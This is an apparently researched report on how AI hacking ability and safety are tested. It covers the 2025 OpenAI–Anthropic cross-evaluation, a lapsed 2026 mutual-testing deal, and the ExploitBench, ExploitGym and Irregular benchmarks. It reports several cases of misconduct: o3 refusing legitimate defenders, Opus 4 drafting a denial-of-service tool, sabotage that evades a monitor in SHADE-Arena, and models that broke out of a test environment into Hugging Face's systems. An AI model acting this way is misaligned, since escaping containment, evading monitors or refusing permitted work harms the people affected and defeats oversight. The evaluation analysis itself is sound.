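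In OpenAI's (2025) tests, Claude models were good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, and did slightly better than o3 on one test of this. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On factual questions without web browsing, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made up more facts. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

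Both companies published findings that made the other look good, which counts in favour of the exercise. Neither risked much, though, because by the time the reports came out OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Opus 4.1, and each could write that its newer model had improved on the faults its competitor had found.

Neither company measured cyber-offence capability, and hacking came up only as one of many kinds of harmful request. In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 4 drafted a tool for knocking websites offline after the simulated user claimed to be doing authorised testing. Claude scored such answers for how concerning they were, which measures the model's willingness to help and is only weak evidence of its skill.

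### A harness built for Claude

Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only harness that it had built and optimised for Claude. It wrote tool calls into the text of the conversation instead of using the dedicated tool-use mechanism in OpenAI's API. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that this put OpenAI's models in a "more difficult and more unfamiliar setting" than OpenAI intended. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all transcripts, often by claiming to use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues did not think this had much effect on their findings about flattery and misuse, which is plausible because those conversations depend less on tools.

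The harness mattered more in SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a model must do a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitoring model noticing. Of the tests in the exercise, this came closest to a capability evaluation. Anthropic used OpenAI's proper tool mechanism here, but its software still discarded each model's hidden reasoning between turns, which could hurt o3 and o4-mini most because they reason at every turn. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage far more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own set-up.

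The handicap therefore made OpenAI's models look safer and Anthropic's own models look more dangerous. Nobody would rig a safety test to favor a competitor, so this was almost certainly an honest limitation. But cyber tests also consist of long tasks that depend on tools, so the same harness would have given OpenAI's models low hacking scores, which a security customer would have read as a sign of a weaker product.

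OpenAI's tests had the opposite problem and may have favored Claude. In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude multi-turn conversations that human testers had found would pull particular models off course. OpenAI acknowledged that it expected Claude to do well on examples aimed at OpenAI's own models, and that Claude might have other weaknesses these conversations did not test.

Both companies warned against exact comparisons between their models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* included Anthropic's warning at the time. A year later Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported without the warning that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers and OpenAI's were more likely to help with harmful queries.

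### The contract that lapsed

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing*, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, who later led the published assessment of Mythos Preview, hoped to extend the joint testing to more areas and future models. But in the official report, Bowman and colleagues, including Carlini, expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in another developer's models. They thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

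The Information reported on 21 September 2026 that the two companies were close to a deal (*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*). Rai (2026) relayed the terms in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. The legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and neither would have kept the other's data. A Chinese brief on the same story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the deal excluded unreleased models.

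Press reports disagreed about whether the talks were still going on. Rai and Mint described a live negotiation. However, The Information's headline has the companies nearing a deal, and its opening lines place the idea in "the recent past", before the summer's security incidents at OpenAI. 华尔街见闻 likewise dates the discussions between the companies and their lawyers to earlier in 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes a podcast's summary that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan writes for investors and reports this at third hand, but it fits the original headline better than the accounts of a live negotiation. Neither company has announced a signed agreement.

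OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to cooperate. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in Claims Journal, reported on 15 September that OpenAI was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) attributes this to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who said the work had been under way for several weeks. It is unclear whether the work includes testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and those evaluators need not be competitors.

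### What a customer's access can measure

If the companies had signed, and had then tried to test hacking ability, they would have run into the safeguards on commercial models. A model's score on a set of attack tasks is roughly

measured score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those attempted.

A model that refuses 80% of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest scores 12%, the same as a much weaker model that attempts every task and solves 12%. The tester can exclude refusals from the score, but this correction is unreliable. The model probably accepts the tasks that look least like attacks, and its success on those may not carry over to the ones it refuses.

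Refusals matter more on long tasks, because a single one can end an attempt. If a model could do every step of a 32-step attack like the one in AISI's cyber range, but had an independent 5% chance of refusing at each step, it would complete the attack only about 19% of the time (0.95³²).

Filters can also change which model the tester is measuring, as they do when Fable 5 hands hacking requests to Opus 4.8.

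In 2025 the companies relaxed some of their external filters for each other. They could have done so again in 2026, although the press reported no such term. Even that would not have been enough, because models also learn to refuse during training, and switching off a filter doesn't undo this. Anthropic had a version of Claude without those refusals, which it used to play the user in 2025, but it gave OpenAI only its commercial models. Government testers, by contrast, receive models with safeguards disabled.

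The no-retention clause would also have caused a problem in a cyber test, where the transcript is the evidence that the model did not take a shortcut. If the tester had to delete its transcripts after the test, nobody could re-grade a disputed result. But if the clause also stopped the developer from keeping the tester's prompts, it would keep the tester's private tasks out of the developer's training data. The reported terms don't make clear which records the clause covered.

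Access limited to models already on sale also comes too late to affect their release. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* describes a September proposal by Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, that competitors test each other's models before launch. The OpenAI–Anthropic terms excluded pre-launch testing. They would also have excluded a model like Mythos Preview until it went on general sale, even though outsiders most wanted an independent score before then.

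With a customer's access, a competitor could still measure how easily someone with an ordinary account gets past the safeguards, how much hacking help the public product gives, and how often it turns away legitimate defenders, as o3 did in Anthropic's simulation. These results would establish a minimum for the model's capability, but not its limit.

### What the terms of service allow

Without a special agreement, even this testing could break the companies' ordinary terms. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models and from bypassing its safety measures. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model, and its usage policy prohibited jailbreaking without prior authorisation. Running a benchmark on a competitor's model does not obviously breach these terms,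 but training on the transcripts would, and a serious attempt to defeat the safeguards needs permission.

*Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (Wired, 2025) reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access that same summer, on 29 July, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This was a reasonable distinction, but Anthropic decided where to draw it. A binding contract would have given the tester a right to access that its competitor could not withdraw so easily, which may have been the most valuable part of the 2026 proposal.

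### Rivals as testers

Few organisations know as much about testing leading models as the companies that build them, and even fewer have the computing power to do it properly. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that there are so many ways to design a test scenario that no single team can explore them all. OpenAI reported that some of Anthropic's tests covered areas outside its usual research, such as whistleblowing. Competitors also have a motive to look hard for flaws. Musk argued that it is better for competitors to assess a company's models than for the company to assess its own. His list of participants included xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies, and he conceded that the method was imperfect. According to La Tercera, his rivals had not accepted the proposal.

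Competitors are more believable when they report a fault in a model than when they report that it can't do something. A company that finds a way past a competitor's safeguards embarrasses it, but the competitor can confirm the finding by repeating the attack, so the tester gains little by making things up. A tester may welcome a low hacking score for a competitor's model, though, and a poor set-up can produce one unintentionally, as Anthropic's harness showed.

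Ehsan argues, however, that a competitor with privileged access would learn a model's capabilities, guardrails and failure modes, and would get the raw material for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's output. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the companies sharing information to detect distillation. For tests on commercial models the worry seems overstated, since a competitor could already buy the same access through the API and a contract could cap the number of requests. It is more serious for cyber tests with safeguards disabled, because a transcript of a successful exploit is good training material for a model learning to write exploits, and customers can't buy one from a model that refuses to produce it.

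*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites unnamed sources who said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that staff of outside evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The risk would be more direct under a deal to test each other's models, because the evaluator would itself be a rival.

Two companies that test each other repeatedly also have a reason to go easy, because each will be tested by the other next time. Ehsan warns that this could become an arrangement in which two dominant companies certify each other and make it harder for smaller ones to enter the market. The 2025 reports show no sign of mutual leniency, since each company identified real faults in the other's models. But leniency in a cyber test would be hard to detect, because a tester could simply give the model a small token budget. Musk's larger group would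 offer some protection, because a strict tester could expose a lenient one.

Liability could also have discouraged the companies from cross-testing. Musk said that a company which released a model after a competitor had raised the alarm would face enormous liability. That gives companies a reason to heed a warning, but Ehsan argues that it also gives their lawyers a reason not to sign, since a company that stays out never receives a written warning. He concludes that cross-testing would have to be compulsory to last. He also thinks Microsoft could profit from such a rule by selling externally checked models. Microsoft has a stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

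Competition law is another, vaguer obstacle. In the United States and Europe, it restricts competitors from exchanging commercially sensitive information and from agreeing to limit what they sell. Mint suggested that the proposed deal could attract regulators' attention. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics described the companies' informal consensus on slowing down as a cartel. Testing models already on sale and publishing the results looks fairly safe by comparison. Giving a competitor an unreleased model would reveal what its maker was about to launch, and agreeing to delay a launch because of the competitor's verdict would be even closer to what the law forbids. The legal risk is greatest for pre-release testing, where a competitor's findings would be most useful.

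## ExploitBench: a university benchmark with commercial partners

Competitors who distrust each other's tests could use one that neither of them wrote. ExploitBench, a public test of exploit-writing, came out of Carnegie Mellon University in May 2026, and within months Anthropic, OpenAI, a Chinese competitor and two governments were using it. Its makers are Seunghyun Lee, a doctoral student who ranked first in Google's reward programme for Chrome flaws in 2024 and 2025, and David Brumley, a professor who is also chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd. Brumley wrote in a Bugcrowd post that he decided to collect data because some articles called Mythos the end of human application security and others called it over-hyped.

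### A ladder instead of pass or fail

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws that Google had already patched in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and much server software. According to the benchmark's website, Lee and Brumley started from the V8 security team's list of flaws that people had exploited in contests or real attacks. No AI developer appears to have had a say in choosing the flaws.

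For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, the patch that fixed it and a short description. It has to build an exploit for the flaw but does not have to find it. Google's defences stay on, including the V8 sandbox, a barrier that stops an attacker who has corrupted V8's memory from reaching the rest of the program. Every model gets the same six tools and 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one tool call.

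Many earlier tests counted a crash as success, and others gave a single pass or fail for a complete exploit. ExploitBench awards up to 16 separate flags per flaw, in five tiers:

- Tier 5, coverage (two flags): the model's input reaches the code that the patch changed.
- Tier 4, reproduction (three flags): the input makes the vulnerable version crash or misbehave in a way the fixed version does not.
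- Tier 3, target-specific control (four flags): the model can read and change memory inside the V8 sandbox.
- Tier 2, general control (five flags): the model gets past the sandbox to the rest of the program's memory.
- Tier 1, full control (two flags): the model redirects the program and finally runs code of its own choosing.

Software inside V8, not an AI judge, checks each flag. For the upper tiers, it sets fresh random values and requires the exploit to succeed in all three rounds, so a memorised answer fails. An audit found 429 submissions with a hard-coded memory address, none of which earned credit. Lee and Brumley say the audit covered 615 runs, although testing nine models three times on each of 41 flaws would make 1,107. The lower number would fit an earlier panel of five models.

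The ladder separates models that would score the same under a single pass mark. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor the small Claude Haiku 4.5 took full control of V8 on any flaw, but Opus 4.7 gained control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws and Haiku on none. The leader's margin also depends on the pass mark. Mythos Preview triggered 37 flaws to GPT-5.5's 27, a modest lead, but it ran its own code on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none.

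### Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5

Bugcrowd presented the first findings at a trade show, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) reported them. Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 flags and reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 flags and reached it on two.

Infosecurity Magazine added that Mythos had "occasional human hints", and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* used almost the same words. Both were wrong about the human, because the test software sends the hints automatically. It tells a model to submit what it has after 50 turns without a submission, tells it how many turns remain once it has used three quarters of them, and asks it to carry on if it stops early.

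Lee and Brumley ran each model with and without nudges, and treat the results without nudges as the main ones. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's harness. The table shows on how many of the 41 flaws at least one of three runs reached each level.

| Model and set-up | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
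| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, nudged | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, nudged | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, nudged | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |

Nudging explains very little of Mythos Preview's lead. *ExploitBench* (2026), a blog summary of the leaderboard on 18 May, gives the model 9.90 with nudges and 9.55 without, and on full control it did slightly worse when nudged. Under the same rule, GPT-5.5 gained a good deal in the middle tiers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse in every tier, partly because about three times as many of its runs ended in connection errors.

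Mythos Preview's figure of 21 flaws combines its results with and without nudges, which gives it six runs at each flaw. GPT-5.5's figure of two is also pooled, and the second success came only in Codex with nudges. GPT-5.5 therefore had more set-ups in which to succeed, which if anything gave it an advantage in the comparison.

A better objection is that the benchmark limits turns rather than spending. Lee and Brumley chose turns because prices and server speeds vary between providers for reasons unrelated to skill. That is sensible for measuring a model, but an attacker has a budget in dollars, and the price of one Mythos Preview run would buy four GPT-5.5 runs, or about 20 in Codex. Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped the public models, since those models stalled with widely varying amounts of their turn budgets left.

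An error in Bugcrowd's publicity makes public models look more dangerous than the data support. Brumley's post says GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on around 50% of flaws, but the paper reports at most two of 41, and the best GPT-5.5 result on the benchmark's website is ten. GPT-5.5 did gain control inside the sandbox on roughly half of the flaws when nudged.

### How independent it was

Brumley called ExploitBench "the first independent benchmark" to measure, step by step, what models can do with a vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Anthropic was among the first to engage with it.

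In an appendix to the paper, dated 15 May, Lee and Brumley disclose that Anthropic gave them API credits for testing its models but had "no involvement in the measurements themselves". But on their website they write that both Anthropic and OpenAI provided credits, that they themselves had no access to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic ran all the Claude models on its own machines, using the benchmark's code. Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic a week after the paper, also say that Anthropic ran the Claude models. The appendix is therefore wrong as worded, and a reader who saw only the paper would think that the university had measured every model.

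Lee and Brumley verified Anthropic's runs by auditing the records, reproducing the results and checking them by hand. This is a strong check on the successes, because an exploit has to work against a fresh copy of V8, and Anthropic could not have faked that by editing a transcript. It is a weaker check on everything else, because nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it left out runs that went badly. The protocol gives some protection, since Anthropic made five runs per flaw and the published tables use the three lowest-numbered runs, not the best three. There is no sign that Anthropic left anything out, but the public cannot check, because the published transcripts cover only the publicly available models.

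A university could hardly have run these tests without help. Three runs per flaw with and without nudges would cost about $62,000 for Mythos Preview alone, based on the paper's estimated average costs for that model. Lee and Brumley also needed places in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for security researchers so that the models wouldn't refuse the tasks. Both companies could in principle have withdrawn the credits and the access.

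Bugcrowd's interest is less obvious but probably more important. It sells reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks that AI developers use to train their models. The tasks include finding, triggering and patching flaws and, under the name Hijack, going beyond a crash to take control of a program. Brumley openly connects this business to the benchmark in his post: "ExploitBench shows the ladder. Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." He adds that Bugcrowd already does this work for some of the leading AI labs, which he does not name. Dave Gerry, Bugcrowd's chief executive, told Infosecurity Magazine that the benchmark and the training environments complement each other.

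Bugcrowd, which does business with AI labs, has no particular reason to want Anthropic to beat OpenAI, since both are possible customers. It does gain from a famous test on which most models do badly and developers want to raise their scores. The paper lists Brumley's affiliation with Bugcrowd on its first page, but its statement on outside influence covers only Anthropic's credits, not Bugcrowd's business with AI labs. Accounts of the benchmark's ownership also differ. The website calls ExploitBench a Carnegie Mellon project, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that Bugcrowd launched it in collaboration with the university's experts.

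Commercial interests affect the tasks and the grading least. Lee and Brumley published the code, the flaws and the test environments, so anyone can see exactly what earns a flag. The claim of independence is weakest for the Mythos Preview numbers, because the party that produced them has the most to gain from them.

### CyberGym and ExploitGym

Two related benchmarks involve AI companies in other ways. Zhun Wang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues built CyberGym in 2025. It has 1,507 tasks drawn from 188 software projects, and a model succeeds at a task by triggering a crash. AI developers have mainly been its users, quoting their scores when they launch a model.

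They helped make ExploitGym. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) traces the idea to February 2026, when the adviser of Nico Schiller, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, proposed a test of exploitation after discussions with researchers from Google. After a CyberGym author gave a talk at the institute, the two groups found they were planning much the same thing and decided to work together. The University of California, Santa Barbara, and Arizona State University also took part.

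Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also contributed to ExploitGym. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both the ExploitGym paper and the Anthropic post that announced Mythos Preview's lead on it. Staff from three competitors were involved, so each company could at least object if the tasks favoured another, whereas ExploitBench had no such balance.

Anthropic again ran its own model, and it also ran Claude Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.7, which Anthropic does not list among its own runs, solved fewer flaws and gave up sooner than Opus 4.6. If the university team ran Opus 4.7 with an outsider's access, some of the difference could come from who did the testing.

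ExploitGym covers far more software than ExploitBench, but its headline results come with defences off, which greatly affects the comparison between the two leading models. On ExploitGym's browser flaws, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 38 to 27. On ExploitBench, with the sandbox on, it won by 18 to none, or 18 to one when GPT-5.5 had Codex, as it did on ExploitGym. Much of Mythos Preview's advantage seems to lie in getting past the last layer of protection, which a test without that layer cannot measure. Epoch AI similarly argues that the older benchmarks hid most of the gap because they were nearly saturated.

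OpenAI also used ExploitGym internally. In July 2026, models it was testing without their safeguards, in an environment with limited internet access, broke out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Decipher, the models were trying to solve the benchmark. ExploitBench's containers have no outside network connection, which lowers the risk that models will escape or look up answers.

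### One test, opposed users

By the summer of 2026, parties that agreed on little else were quoting ExploitBench. US and UK government testers used it in July on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws. In August Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published scores for its new model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists them beside the figures Z.ai gave for its competitors:

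| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | not listed | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | not listed | 24.4% |

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself. The model came first on CyberGym by 0.7 points, or about ten tasks out of 1,507, a lead that a different harness or a few more attempts could reverse. On ExploitBench it trailed Mythos 5 by almost 24 points. Someone could cite CyberGym to argue that China had caught up, or ExploitBench to argue that it hadn't. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported both results, but named the Anthropic model as Fable 5 rather than Mythos 5. The distinction matters because the public Fable 5 has filters.

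Z.ai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used the scores for opposite purposes. Z.ai said it delayed the weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access because of the model's ability, and it said open models help defenders. On 17 August Brockman linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page in a warning that open-weight models this capable would speed up attacks. Neither side had any reason to dispute the scores, because Z.ai wanted to look capable and a competitor who favours restrictions on open models benefits when one looks capable.

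A public test lets third parties dispute reported scores. Once Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3, anyone can run the model through ExploitBench. Testing Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 cost under $7 per run, or about $800 for the full set of three runs per flaw. Checking a closed model costs far more and requires the developer's permission, so a public benchmark constrains Z.ai more than it does Anthropic or OpenAI.

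Even on the same tasks, the order of the two leading American models depends on which company's table is used. Z.ai's comparison gives GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%, behind Mythos 5, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives it 78.5%, which would put it ahead.

The percentages also undo some of what the ladder was for. The headline score is the average number of flags divided by 16:

score = (average flags per flaw) / 16.

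A model that reached the first three tiers on every flaw but never got past the sandbox would earn nine flags each time and score 56%. A model that took full control on 20 flaws and only reached the patched code on the other 21 would average 8.8 flags and score 55%, but it would be much more dangerous. Z.ai's 54.4% could come from a model close to either. The number of flaws on which a model ran its own code, which the government testers gave for Kimi K3, is more useful than the average score.

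### Old flaws, new flaws

All 41 flaws and their patches are public, as are many write-ups. Lee and Brumley say they have no held-out set and cannot rule out that models were trained on this material. The random values stop a model from pasting in a published exploit, but not from reusing its method.

Brumley's post cites CVE-2024-0519, a flaw with no public exploit, as evidence that Mythos Preview was not just remembering. But Mythos Preview mostly failed on that flaw, which weakens the example. According to the website's data, it averaged two of 16 flags without nudges and four with them. This one result doesn't show that memory explains the others, since a flaw with no public exploit may simply be harder. CVE-2023-6702 is a better example. Lee and another expert had privately discussed an approach to exploiting it, which they dismissed as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that approach,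 and Lee knew of no public information on the technique.

In September, less than four months after the benchmark's release, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it when tested without production safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that models' exposure to old flaws had affected such results, and built its own version from V8 flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%.

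Contamination may explain some of the fall from 100% to 39%, but Lee and Brumley chose flaws that people had already exploited. Unless OpenAI did the same with the recent flaws, some of those may be very hard or impossible to exploit. Astra also found and used two flaws during the test that nobody had known about, so it can't have memorised them.

The new set restores a fair test of skill but reduces public scrutiny. OpenAI built it, ran it and reported scores only for its own two models. Lee and Brumley had pointed out that extending ExploitBench takes only a patch, so a neutral party could publish a fresh set every few months.

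Fresh flaws would help less against training on similar tasks. Lee and Brumley recommend their grader for training as well as testing, because its exact scores make a clean reward signal, and they do not hold back any of the flaws from training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, and the model scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2. Such a rise can be entirely real, because models get better at writing exploits with practice. It can also overstate how well the model would do against software unlike V8, and Brumley warned in Infosecurity Magazine against extending the results to web applications.

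## Irregular: a private test-maker that works for the AI developers

ExploitBench is open to anyone, including developers who want to train on it, but Irregular keeps its tasks private. The company, which has a few dozen employees in Tel Aviv, sells testing to the developers whose models it measures.

Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who had worked in Google's research department, founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that the company announced $80 million of funding in September 2025, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and that CNBC put its value at $450 million. Irregular says its work has influenced the testing of OpenAI's models, including GPT-4 and GPT-5, and of Anthropic's Claude 4, and has also reached Google DeepMind. Meta also uses its work.

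The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes Irregular scoring how well a model hacks and then recommending safeguards. Irregular also worked with AISI on its study of token budgets, and it publishes its own benchmark and assessments of Chinese models that compete with its customers' products. It therefore supplies AI developers while also publishing comparisons between them and their rivals.

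### The private library

Irregular described its cyber tasks in general terms in 2025. In some, the model must find and exploit a flaw. In others, it must work without setting off monitoring systems or reach a goal inside a simulated network. The tasks have five levels of difficulty, from "strawman" tasks, which check only that the model can follow simple orders, to "expert" tasks meant to challenge top professionals. The model gets a goal, some tools and a limited number of interactions, and it passes if the flag appears anywhere in its commands, their output or its own text. Applying this rule takes no judgement, but it is looser than ExploitGym's, which also required the model to have used the intended flaw.

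Irregular writes most of these tasks itself because models memorise public ones, which is a good reason given how much better AI agents did on old puzzles than on new ones. The other main reason to use a company like Irregular is breadth. Anthropic, one of its customers, explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that outside partners offer more varied test environments than Anthropic could build alone and provide an independent assessment.

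The tasks are not secret from the developers, though. Anthropic supplied its own prompt for some of Irregular's tests and could read the records of the runs, so its staff could see the tasks. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained a model on them. But with a private test set of this kind, the companies being measured can see the tasks, while members of the public who want to check a published score cannot.

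According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company usually does thousands of runs within about 48 to 72 hours when it tests a model before release, covering at least the new model and an older one for comparison. Irregular doesn't start from scratch each time, but it has little time to adapt a harness to an unfamiliar model, so its scores are probably closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to an upper bound.

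### CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber

Irregular sorts its published results into three suites. Atomic Tasks are self-contained technical problems. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attack scenarios in which a model must track its progress across several systems and recover from setbacks. FrontierCyber, whose design Irregular published in June 2026, tests models on real software and devices.

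For its multi-stage tests, Irregular bases each scenario on real attack patterns, simulates the whole environment and gives the model an objective. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, so the benchmark could not distinguish between them. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026.

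Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real systems instead of an invented scenario. Its targets include phones, routers, databases and widely used programs such as FFmpeg and PostgreSQL, with their normal defences on where the set-up allows. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hint of where to look. It chooses the system, the goal (reading a protected file, for instance) and the model's starting position, including its tools, information and budget. The model has to find its own way to the goal, and a hidden flag appears only if it gets there. Some challenges use an old version of a program with a known flaw, and Irregular labels those separately because they test exploitation rather than discovery.

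A planted flaw comes with a known difficulty, since its author knows how to exploit it. Here nobody has solved the challenge beforehand, so Irregular estimates the difficulty before any model runs and sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. The estimate draws on features such as the programming language, how much of the code the model can see, how thoroughly experts have already searched it, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the defences are. For a phone or other device, Irregular starts from the closest piece of ordinary software and adjusts:

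difficulty = software score × surface × objective × setting,

where the last three terms allow for the model's way in, the goal and the state of the device. The published design gives no values for these adjustments. After the runs, Irregular compares its estimates with what the models managed.

When a model fails a FrontierCyber challenge, the model may be too weak, or there may be no practical way in. Capture-the-flag tasks don't have this ambiguity because they are solvable. Irregular deals with this by judging a model on the whole suite and never on one challenge, which works if the suite is large and varied. Irregular calls the suite large but doesn't say how many challenges it contains.

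Irregular plants markers in the test systems to learn more from failed attempts. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* calls these markers "tripwires". For example, a phone's browser has no legitimate way of knowing which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal. Irregular gives separate credit for this partial progress, as ExploitBench does, but human experts rather than software decide much of it, helped by an AI agent they have calibrated against their own grading. Irregular had warned in 2025 that relying on human judgement makes results subjective, and it still requires automatic proof for full solutions.

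Real systems also change as their makers patch flaws and strengthen defences, and a flaw unknown one month may have a public write-up the next. Irregular therefore ties each evaluation to a snapshot, a dated record of the challenges, software versions, goals and scoring rules. But if Irregular tests one model in June and another in September on the same snapshot, the test may be easier for the second because some of the flaws have become public. Irregular's rule is to compare models only when it ran them on the same snapshot at the same time, and to report the date.

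A developer's private knowledge could skew the comparison without outsiders noticing. Anthropic's search for unknown flaws included FFmpeg, for example, and if a model were trained on the records of such a search, its training data might include a flaw that FrontierCyber treats as undiscovered. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Irregular reported in June that models had solved some challenges, made partial progress on others and found new flaws in several real systems. It said newer generations did measurably better than older ones, but it named no models and gave no scores. It promised a fuller report.

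### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

Irregular's assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, also recounts how Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had done in an earlier evaluation.

| Suite | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Tasks | no result given in the Kimi K3 assessment | solved several challenges |
| CyScenarioBench | solved none, though it often completed an early stage | at least one verified solve, the first by an open-weight model Irregular had tested |
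| FrontierCyber | relevant research skill, but no validated security impact | no verified solves, but "meaningful progress" |

Irregular concluded that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions and that open models might be closing the gap with closed models on some long tasks. It also found that the strongest closed models still had a clear advantage, which it attributed more to their reliability over long operations than to their knowledge of security.

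Irregular gives little information on most of the five questions about a test's origins. It built the suites, ran Kimi K3 on its own copy of the model and decided what to publish. It doesn't say who, if anyone, commissioned the assessment, so it could be paid work, marketing or research. The only comparison model it names is GLM-5.2, and it doesn't identify the "strongest closed frontier models". It gives no success rates, token budgets or numbers of attempts. It doesn't say which FrontierCyber snapshot it used or when, although its own rules call for the date. It also doesn't say how many of the challenges that Kimi K3 failed were in the Easy band, which would help readers tell whether the model was weak or the test was harder than Irregular had predicted.

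An outsider can repeat very little of this. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, the tasks were public but the model was not. Anyone with enough hardware for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters can run Kimi K3, but only Irregular and those it chooses to work with have the tests.

Irregular's customers include the American companies that make leading closed models. These companies benefit from reports that their products are still ahead, and some also benefit from warnings that open models are catching up. Irregular gains too, since worry about AI hacking creates demand for its tests. Neither the Kimi K3 assessment nor Irregular's August post about its test environments discusses conflicts of interest.

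The ranking is probably still right, since Z.ai's ExploitBench figures put the models in the same order even though Z.ai had an incentive to play down the American lead. But no public test supports Irregular's explanation of the gap, which is that Kimi K3 lacks reliability more than knowledge. Irregular bases that claim on its own reading of records that outsiders can't see.

### Tests that reached real organisations

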